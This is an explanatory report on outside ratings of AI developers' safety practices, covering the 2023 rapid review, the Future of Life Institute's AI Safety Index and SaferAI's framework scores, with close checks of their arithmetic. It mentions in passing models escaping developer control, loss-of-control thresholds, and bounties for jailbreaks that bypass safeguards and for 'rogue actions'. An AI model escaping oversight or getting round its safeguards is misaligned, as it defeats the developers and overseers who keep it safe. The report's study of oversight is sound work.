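# Independent ratings of AI safety practices at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

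## What the ratings grade, and the first attempt in 2023

In a safety rating, or scorecard, outsiders publicly grade an AI developer's safety practices using criteria they state openly. Since 2023, two nonprofits, several groups of academics and one independent researcher have rated companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most of the practices they grade concern severe risks, such as the risk that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control.

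Outside groups rate these companies' safety practices because the companies otherwise grade themselves. The companies began voluntarily publishing their safety policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR. California now requires large developers to publish one, but the company still writes the policy, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each frontier model its risk level, and either of them can approve its release. At Microsoft, company executives make the final decision, and internal experts who are independent of the team that built the model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. Outsiders who want to know how careful these companies are have to rely mostly on what the companies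 choose to publish.

### The documents and the terms

The main document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft first runs its most advanced models through general benchmarks of reasoning, tool use and software engineering. If a model shows frontier-level ability on these, testers try to draw out everything it can do in each dangerous area and then rate it low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "high" means that the model gives meaningful help either to someone with a general scientific education who wants to make a known weapon, or to a PhD-level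 expert who wants to make a new one. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards until a second assessment rates it medium or low. If it cannot lower the rating that far, it commits to pausing development and deployment.

Two people could easily disagree about how much help is "meaningful". Microsoft keeps its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible while the science of testing is young. It also lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as dangers it tracks but has not yet set thresholds for either, so a rater has to decide how much credit to give for naming a risk without setting a threshold.

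When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card (or system card), which reports the model's abilities, tests and limits. Google helped create the format. Meta's counterpart is the preparedness report, which it commits to publishing for each frontier release, with trade secrets removed. Raters learn what a company intends to do from its framework and what it reports having done from its model card.

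Raters grade safety practice by breaking it down into indicators, also called criteria. An indicator is one item on which to score a company, such as whether it pays for reports of safety flaws. A grade built this way can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is the degree to which other graders, or the same graders later, would give the same score to the same evidence. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. A score can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, ten graders could all agree on whether a company has published a framework, but their agreement would be poor evidence that its models are safe.

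### The four companies

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, with a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some lesser risks.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was for several years best known in AI for its freely downloadable Llama models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes Muse Spark as the company's most powerful model. In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

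Microsoft has used frontier models from its partner OpenAI and developed its own models for specific uses such as transcription, according to Herrera (2026) in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*. Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later.

In July 2026, Amazon began retiring most of its Nova models (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). On December 1, it released Ergo, which anyone can download and which Amazon (2026) describes as a frontier model. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets "critical capability thresholds" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

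### The Seoul commitments

All four companies had promised governments that they would publish a safety framework before the AI summit in France in early 2025. They made the promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments* lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the 16 companies that agreed.

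The text, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out in full, contains eight numbered commitments. The first five concern managing risk. A company will:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how its safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds;
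- fix in advance what it will do if a model reaches one, up to not developing or deploying the model at all;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The sixth commitment is to assign people and resources to the work. Under the seventh, companies will publish how they are carrying out the first six, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Under the eighth, they will explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, "if at all", so a company that involved no outsiders and said so would comply.

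The signatories also affirmed a list of current good practices, many of which raters later turned into indicators. The list includes red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

The commitments are voluntary, and the text names no body to check them and no penalty for breaking them. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the French summit. By December 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20, but METR counted only 12 published frameworks.

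### The rapid review of October 2023

The first rating of these companies came before nearly all of this. In the autumn of 2023, while preparing an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. On October 27 it released their answers alongside its own document, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which covered the same areas in detail. They were "responsible capability scaling" (roughly what a safety framework now covers), testing, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, misuse and training data.

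Fifteen researchers, led by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, then compared the two sets of documents. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* drew 42 practices from the government's text and scored six companies on each. A company got 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 if it possibly did and 0 if it did not. At least two people checked every score. The reviewers converted each total, out of a maximum of 84, into a percentage and then a letter grade, from A for 90% and above to F for below 50%.

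Anthropic came first with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75%, a C on the reviewers' scale, and OpenAI scored 74%. Amazon scored 58%, an E, and Meta scored 48%, an F. One point out of 84 is worth about 1.2 percentage points, so changing a single "maybe" to a "meets" would have brought OpenAI level with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Google DeepMind scored fairly well overall. Most of the points it lost were for capability scaling, because the reviewers were scoring policies and it had not published one. In its answer to the government, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that it was still preparing its risk management for future frontier models. It described a scheme it was exploring, in which staff would place a model in a risk category before training, watch for unexpected performance during training, and apply matching safeguards afterwards.

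Microsoft lost points in the same area because it referred the government to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing. Microsoft (2023) had asked for its answer to be read alongside OpenAI's, since OpenAI built the frontier models that Microsoft sold. It also described a joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board, which had procedures dating from 2021 and had reviewed models including GPT-4. The reviewers called Microsoft's security controls excellent but wanted a firmer commitment on model weights, such as a rule that more than one person must authorise access.

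Amazon's answer was short. It was strong on the physical security of data centres but weak on reporting and information sharing, where Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found no mention of model cards and no commitment to outside audits. An answer could omit practices that a company did follow, because the government released its detailed list on the same day as the companies' answers, and the companies may have had little more than the nine headings to work from. Anthropic seems to have lost points this way. The reviewers thought it took the questions about data to concern only its users' data, and so left out how it handled training data.

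Meta's low score came mainly from the security of model weights and the prevention of misuse. At the time, Meta openly released the weights of its leading models. A developer that does this cannot keep the weights secret or recall the model, and can see little of what people do with it. The reviewers acknowledged that open release was hotly debated, as it still is, and the government acknowledged in its own text that publishing low-risk models can help outsiders study their safety. The 48% therefore partly reflects a release decision on which informed people disagreed. The same criteria would affect the companies differently today, because Amazon has released Ergo with open weights and Meta launched Muse Spark without them.

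The percentages come from what Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called a rapid exercise. They invited criticism and published their spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own scores. A larger difficulty in interpreting the percentages is that the reviewers treated the 42 items as best practices that companies "should be following", whereas the UK government had called its document a "potential menu" and said it was not recommending any particular combination of policies. Amazon's score of 58% therefore means that its answer earned 58% of the points available for a list of possible practices. Every item counted equally, so preparing to halt a dangerous model earned no more than any other practice.

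Some items also barely distinguished the companies. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that its wording was too vague to be useful. None of the companies invited outsiders to examine their training data or had prepared for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

The review's description of the companies is now out of date. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both have frameworks now, so the gap that lowered their scores most has closed, at least on paper. The review's method of choosing a list of practices, reading what companies publish and adding up points has lasted much better. One of the reviewers, Zach Stein-Perlman, later built his own scorecard, AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety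 Index, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates safety frameworks. Academics have produced the other two: a study of whether companies kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, on how much developers disclose about their models.

| Rating | Who makes it | What it examines | Which of the four it covers |
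|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid review (2023) | 15 researchers, led from Cambridge | Documents: answers to the UK government | All four |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Documents, conduct and disclosure | Google DeepMind and Meta |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Documents: safety frameworks | All four |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Mainly conduct, judged from public evidence | Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
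| White House commitments study | Academic researchers | Conduct, as far as companies disclose it | All four (Google as a whole) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Academic researchers, led from Stanford | Disclosure | All four (Google as a whole; Microsoft not in every edition) |

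## How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on experts to weigh the evidence, whereas the rapid review added up points for 42 equally weighted practices. The institute's staff gather evidence about each company, and a panel of experts reads it and chooses letter grades. In the summer 2026 edition, published in July, Google DeepMind got a C, with a score of 2.01 on a scale that runs up to 4.3. Meta got a D+ (1.32), and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+ (2.66).

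### The indicators and the companies

The edition has 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five come from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover how a company responds to serious incidents and how it governs military use of its AI.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws | C+ | D+ |
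| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use | C | D- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Identifying risks, setting thresholds, safeguards, oversight | C | C- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, safety research | D | F |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing | C- | D+ |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing a model's standing instructions, voluntary commitments, lobbying | B- | D+ |
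| Overall | 37 | | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

The four safety-framework indicators come from SaferAI, although the institute's own panel does the grading.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it contains, so indicators can have very different weights. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so if a reviewer weighed the four evenly, whistleblowing would make up an eighth of a company's overall grade. Testing models for dangerous capabilities is one of six indicators in its domain, so at even weights it would make up one thirty-sixth. Reviewers can correct for this by weighing the indicators within a domain as they like, but they cannot change how much the domain counts.

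Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators record voluntary cooperation, such as signing the Seoul commitments. One of the five records whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company that ignores the survey does worse on that indicator and leaves the reviewers with less evidence on several others.

To choose the companies, the Future of Life Institute started from the April 11, 2026 Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. It also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and three Chinese companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai), but not Microsoft or Amazon. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more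 edition because the company was still investing heavily in research.

### The evidence and the panel

The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and sent it to the panel the same day. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies publish, such as model cards and safety frameworks. The staff preferred these to second-hand accounts, but used journalism for practices the companies had not disclosed. They took benchmark results from outside organisations.

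They arranged all this in grading sheets, which contain a definition of each indicator, a reason for including it and a column of facts about each company. Many sheets also quote related rules, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute includes these rules as context and does not tie any grade to them.

The survey fills some of the gaps in the public record. The Future of Life Institute e-mailed it to the companies on April 20. It has 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on models that a company uses internally and nine on safety practices and teams. Most are multiple choice, and companies can skip any of them. The institute publishes the answers. Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

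In its answers, Meta disclosed that it has a whistleblower policy covering its frontier AI staff. It keeps the full text internal but includes a summary in its public code of conduct. Google DeepMind reported "no changes since last year" on whistleblowing and skipped the rest of that part. The sheet on outside testing shows that Google DeepMind gave at least one tester two to three weeks of continuous access to a model before release, pays testers for their time, and has the final say over the summaries it publishes.

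Seven reviewers graded the companies. Five are computer scientists or machine-learning researchers: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. They volunteered, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and the institute's description of its method does not give the number of reviewers for each domain.

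The panel had much less evidence for some companies than for others. Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are sets of benchmark results, and Meta's entry for Muse Spark is "Not available" in all four. Reviewers had to grade Meta in this domain on other evidence, such as privacy, watermarking and its record of incidents. One reviewer cited a $375 million verdict in New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The verdict is little evidence of how Muse Spark behaves, so Meta's D- is not a test result for the model.

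The sheet lists an average of 0.87 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University scored from 0 to 1. That average leaves out BBQ, a test of social bias on which Gemini scored 0.00. With BBQ included, the average is 0.70. Leaving it out may be reasonable, because BBQ counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so a model that formats its answers wrongly could score zero without being biased. But the sheet has no note explaining the omission, which moves Gemini from seventh to joint fourth among the eight models with results.

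A second Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse. Gemini's average is 0.77, but its scores in the four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average cannot be lower than every score in it, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different run.

### One indicator, from evidence to grade

One of the six Risk Assessment indicators covers bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The Future of Life Institute is mainly interested in flaws in how a model behaves, and less in ordinary software bugs. Its examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, and attacks that extract data from the model. In the sheet, the institute asks reviewers to consider what kinds of flaw qualify, how much the company pays, how it handles reports and whether it publishes its rules.

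Google's reward scheme for reporting AI flaws is open to almost anyone and pays up to $20,000, with the highest rewards for "rogue actions" in its flagship products. Meta pays between $500 and $30,000, but only for privacy or security problems, such as ways to extract training data. It had not updated its reporting channels since it released Muse Spark, and one of them was still an e-mail address for Llama. Anthropic runs a private scheme that pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI was offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its test questions on biological risk. xAI excludes model behaviour from its scheme, and the staff found no public scheme at the other four companies.

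Google's scheme is hard to rank against Meta's, which has a higher top payment but a narrower scope. Data extraction, however, is one of the flaws that the indicator names. Reviewers do not have to settle this, because they do not grade the indicator separately. They consider it together with the other five and give each company one letter grade for the whole domain.

The grading form includes a short description of each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, an A means "comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations" with independent review and no potential for serious harm. A C means partial assessments with little outside input, and serious harms that are mostly under control. A D means fragmented assessments with no external review, and serious harms that are poorly controlled. None of the descriptions mentions bug bounties. They also combine how well a company measures danger with how well it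 controls it, though a company could measure danger well and control it badly.

The grade depends heavily on how a reviewer interprets "external review". Another indicator in the same domain covers whether independent experts have checked a company's own safety evaluations, and the staff found no mention of this at any of the nine companies. If external review means only this kind of check, no company should get more than about a D. A looser reading also counts outside testing, which makes Meta look fairly good. Its sheet lists eight outside organisations that worked on Muse Spark, compared with three for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel seems to have read the scale loosely, since three companies got a C+, but it still gave Meta only a D+. In the published comments, reviewers credit Meta with doing more internal and external evaluations but fault it for not testing for manipulation.

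Bug bounties can have only a small effect on a company's overall grade. Suppose every reviewer weighted the six indicators equally and raised Meta's bug bounty scheme from an F to an A, which is a gain of four points. Because this is one of six indicators in one of six domains, Meta's overall score would rise by 4/36, or 0.11, and its grade would still be a D+.

In its summary of Meta's progress, the Future of Life Institute writes that the company's bug bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but according to the grading sheet, Meta restricts them to privacy and security. The institute's staff may have had other information, or someone may have made a mistake. The reviewers may have relied on either version, so an outsider cannot find out how much credit Meta received for the bounties.

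### The arithmetic

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on, down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

Anyone who tries this with Meta's six published letters gets the wrong answer:

(1.3 + 0.7 + 1.7 + 0 + 1.3 + 1.3) / 6 = 6.3 / 6 = 1.05

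Meta's published score is 1.32, which would require its six domain scores to add up to about 7.92. The Future of Life Institute probably averages the exact domain scores and prints the highest letter grade that each score fully reaches. A D+ would then cover scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7, and an F would cover anything below 0.7. Under this method, Meta's letters would fit any overall score from 1.05 to just under 1.47, which includes 1.32. If the institute instead rounded to the nearest grade, Meta's letters could average at most 1.26.

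The overall grades fit the same rule. Anthropic got a C+ with a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). xAI got an F with 0.65, which is close to a D- (0.7). For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the letter grades, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would tend to make it higher for some companies and lower for others. The institute calls its numbers "grade boundaries", which is consistent with rounding down, but it does not state the rule.

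The rule changes the results a good deal. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would move up:

- Anthropic to a B-
- OpenAI to a C+
- Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D
- xAI and DeepSeek to a D-

Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral would keep their current grades. Only Mistral would fail, whereas one of the institute's key findings is that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Rounding scores down is defensible, since a company then has to reach a grade in full to receive it. But readers who see only the letter grades will think somewhat worse of most companies than the reviewers did.

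Google DeepMind's overall score is 0.01 above a grade boundary, and Meta's is 0.02 above one. If one of four reviewers in a domain lowered Google DeepMind's grade from a C to a C-, its domain score would fall by 0.075 and its overall score by about 0.0125, which would put the overall score right at the boundary.

Companies with the same letter grade can also have different scores. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reported a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, almost a full grade step apart. Another 0.02 would have given OpenAI a C+.

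The decimal scores are therefore a better guide than the letter grades. Google DeepMind's score is 0.69 higher than Meta's, which is a large gap. To close it, Meta would have to gain about two steps in each of the six domains, for example from a D+ to a C. Rounding cannot explain this difference, and one or two unusually strict reviewers probably could not either.

### What outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers agreed, which would be evidence of how reliable the scores are. A domain score of 1.3 could mean that four reviewers all gave a D+. Grades of C, C-, D and D- would average 1.35 and produce the same letter, although the highest and lowest differ by more than a full grade.

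The published comments show some disagreement about how to treat missing evidence. In Governance & Accountability, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. The first group treated the missing evidence as a gap, while the second gave it some weight in the companies' favour. This choice could affect many of the grades for companies that publish little.

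Comparisons between domains are uncertain because different people graded different domains. Existential Safety has the lowest grades of the six domains. The companies' plans for controlling very advanced AI may be their weakest area, but the reviewers for that domain may also have been stricter. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable because each reviewer is asked to grade all nine companies.

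Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they deal with professionally. The institute could keep that benefit and still publish the number of reviewers in each domain and the highest and lowest grade for each company. It could also publish the domain scores as decimals. It writes that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there, so readers cannot check the ranking.

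The institute argues that experts who set their own weights can emphasise what they consider most important. This is an advantage over the equal weights of the 2023 review. Anyone setting fixed weights would have to decide in advance, and justify, how much watermarking should count compared with tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Experts can also compare a company's policies with what it does, which a checklist based only on documents would miss. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways.

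However, readers cannot reproduce the grades. Readers of the 2023 review could enter their own scores, but a reader who disagrees with Meta's D+ in Risk Assessment cannot tell which of the six indicators lowered it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges part of this, describing an "inherent tension" between expert discretion and consistency and noting that the panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

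Inconsistencies that careful editing would have caught also make the grading harder to follow. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results and a C+ in the paragraph above it. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C if rounded down and a C+ if rounded to the nearest grade, so the two grades may come from different rules. In its key findings on Existential Safety, the institute writes that "no company exceeds C-", which is true but misleading because the best grade in that domain is a D+. On its web page for the edition, the institute describes a scale with no plus or minus grades, which could not have produced most of the published results. It also refers to a survey of 35 questions, but the survey has 34, and one grading sheet cites an answer to question 44.

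Those slips affect how readers understand the results, but probably not the grades themselves. Errors in the grading sheets are more serious because the reviewers worked from them. Besides the odd figures for Gemini, one sheet lists a survey answer about emergency plans and drills under Alibaba Cloud, which did not return the survey. The answer may belong to Z.ai, which did return it and is listed just above Alibaba Cloud in the same table. The institute's commentary also puts Meta at a disadvantage by wrongly stating that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing came before or after it began using a model widely inside the company. According to the grading sheet, Meta disclosed this too, and its outside tests came first, which is the safer order. OpenAI finished its tests afterwards.

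Even perfect sheets would rely largely on the companies' own reports, which the institute says it cannot verify and has to assume are true. It also says it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. For this reason, it left out some important practices, including how well a company protects its model weights from theft, which companies rarely describe in enough detail to grade.

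## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI scores only what each company has written in its safety framework. It does not consider model cards, research papers, or the news reports, benchmark results and survey answers that the Future of Life Institute's panel reads.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 companies that had published a framework as they promised in Seoul. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind got 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon each got the median score of 18%.

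### How a framework becomes a percentage

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from an earlier paper, led by its founder, Siméon Campos, on applying risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to frontier AI. The central idea is that a company should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, ideally as a number, such as a chance below 1% per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It would then choose measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a benchmark, and decide how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches that score. Finally, it would explain why safeguards that work that well keep the risk below the accepted level.

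The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, how it searches for unknown ones, and whether it works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts, where it sets its thresholds, and whether it would stop if its safeguards fell short.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and the tests that show whether they still work.
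- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and how the company handles audits, whistleblowing and disclosure.

A company gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 10% on one it barely acknowledges. A partial answer with few details gets 25%, a structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and a thorough one with minor gaps gets 75%. Excellent answers get 90% and exemplary ones get 100%. SaferAI gives lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", because outsiders can learn little about a company's plans from tentative wording.

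SaferAI weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance, and the weights vary widely. Naming the main known risks is worth 5 of the 100 points, while promising that outside evaluators can write up their findings without interference is worth less than 0.2 of a point. All 12 companies scored zero on that promise, and making it would probably not change a company's published percentage.

On a few criteria, a company can earn marks in more than one way, and SaferAI counts whichever gives the higher mark. For model security, for example, a company can describe its measures and show that they are sufficient, or commit to a strong outside check.

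One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. Because a different person scored governance, a company's governance score is harder to compare with its other three scores than with other companies' governance scores.

SaferAI published a mark, a reason and any relevant quotations for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, usually with advice on how to improve. The text runs to more than 100,000 words. A reader who disagrees with a mark can look up the passage behind it, change the mark and recalculate the total, which readers of the AI Safety Index cannot do.

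### One criterion, from text to mark

One of the risk treatment criteria covers how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous capabilities. A model can become more capable after its release, for instance when someone gives it new tools or fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task). For full marks, a company has to repeat its tests both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount, and it has to justify this schedule. Anthropic was the only company to score 100%.

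Microsoft got 75% for promising to run its initial checks and repeat its deeper assessments at least every six months. SaferAI withheld the remaining marks because Microsoft had not linked this schedule to computing power. That reading seems right. Microsoft required initial checks for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but this rule determined which models it would test and did not affect how often it would retest them.

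Amazon got 0%. The company says in its framework that it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before deployment, and promises to re-test a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully increase its abilities. SaferAI objected that Amazon gave no specific frequency. That is a fair reason for a low mark, but 0% is meant for criteria that a company does not mention. Google DeepMind got 10% for promising "regular" evaluations, and Amazon's commitment to re-test before major updates is at least as informative.

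The criterion is worth 1.25 of the 100 points. If SaferAI had given Amazon 25% on it, Amazon's overall score would have risen by about 0.3 points and still rounded to 18%. Most single marks have a similarly small effect, so a company's overall score can be fairly stable even if some of its marks are debatable.

### The scores

| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
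|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Median of the 12 companies | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Each company's overall score is the average of its four dimension scores. For Microsoft:

(7 + 13 + 28 + 25) / 4 = 73 / 4 = 18.25

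The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion.

The four overall scores are close together, and the order of Meta and Google DeepMind means very little. Part of Meta's lead seems to come from an arithmetic mistake. On the three criteria for risk thresholds, Meta's marks were 50%, 0% and 25%. With SaferAI's weights, these average 25%, but the published subtotal is 33%. The same subtotal for the South Korean company Naver is 15%, although its marks were 10%, 0% and 0%, which cannot average more than 10%. Recalculating the overall scores from the individual marks gives Meta about 20.8% and Google DeepMind about 20.4%. If SaferAI had given Meta 10% instead of 25% for its coverage of known risks, Google DeepMind would have been ahead.

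Microsoft and Amazon did relatively well on safeguards and governance, but badly on explaining which dangers they were guarding against and how much risk they would accept. Meta did best on those questions and much worse on governance.

### Microsoft

Microsoft scored 7% for risk identification, the joint lowest of the 12 companies. The version of its framework that SaferAI scored covered weapons, cyberattacks and "advanced autonomy", which included AI research. SaferAI gave Microsoft 25% for this coverage and 0% for justifying what it left out, because the company did not explain why it omitted manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft also got 0% for risk models, which describe the steps by which an AI model could lead to a particular harm. Its highest mark for risk identification was 50%, for assessing the severity and likelihood of possible risks and including the most important ones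 in its framework.

Microsoft's score for risk analysis was not much better, at 13%. Its risk levels depended on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (useful extra help to an attacker) that it did not define precisely. Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds stay flexible, but SaferAI replied that numbers can be flexible too. Microsoft could publish the tests and cut-offs it uses now, and change them as the science improves. Until then, outsiders would find even a cautious estimate easier to predict than a judgement about what counts as "meaningful".

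SaferAI also assessed whether Microsoft had specified how well its safeguards against misuse would have to work before it released a dangerous model. The framework required only further review and mitigations for models rated high or critical. Microsoft scored 10% because an outsider could not tell from this requirement when the review would be complete.

SaferAI's mark for Microsoft's promise to pause development and deployment looks too low. SaferAI called the promise a clear commitment but gave it only 25%, because Microsoft had not linked the pause to precise thresholds or described how it would carry it out. xAI got 50% for writing that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", a promise that Stelling and colleagues themselves call heavily hedged. If "will" deserves a higher mark than "may", Microsoft should have scored at least as well as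 xAI. Another 25 percentage points on this criterion would have raised Microsoft's overall score to about 19%.

Microsoft did better on testing, with 75% for its efforts to find out everything a model can do. Its testers would fine-tune the model, give it tools, or have several copies work together, and they would consider the resources a real attacker might have. A test that uses only simple prompts could miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. SaferAI wanted more detail, such as how much computing power Microsoft would use for fine-tuning.

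Microsoft also got 75% for describing how it would protect models from theft. For high-risk models, it listed encryption of the model weights, attacks by its own security testers and strict limits on access. For critical-risk models, it acknowledged that security practices still needed work and mentioned measures it would probably need, such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave a network. But SaferAI gave it only 10% for evidence that its measures would be sufficient. A list of good measures is weaker evidence than a test in which skilled attackers fail to steal the weights, and Microsoft did not say what result would count as a pass.

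In governance, Microsoft had the highest mark of any company on three criteria:

- 75% for giving particular executives responsibility for risk decisions
- 50% for placing the framework under the company's independent internal audit
- 90% for explaining its governance structure to the public

SaferAI also gave Microsoft 75% for its channels for reporting concerns, which allow anonymity and protect staff from retaliation. But it found no management risk committee, no plan for incidents and nobody whose job is to challenge executives' decisions, and gave 0% for each. Microsoft's overall governance score was therefore only 25%.

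### Amazon

Amazon got 74% for the security of its models, the highest of the 12 companies. Its framework has nearly three pages on security measures, which include isolated networks, encryption of all model data, and hardware keys that staff need to log in. For some critical software, such as encryption and access control, Amazon also uses formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. If an update fails the proof, Amazon's systems reject it automatically.

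SaferAI scored Amazon's security measures fairly generously. It gave Amazon 90% for defining them for every threshold, although Amazon had not linked them to its thresholds or explained how they would differ for a more dangerous model. SaferAI assumed that Amazon applies all the measures to all its models. It also gave Amazon 50% for proof that the measures are sufficient, partly because formal methods could easily provide such proof in future.

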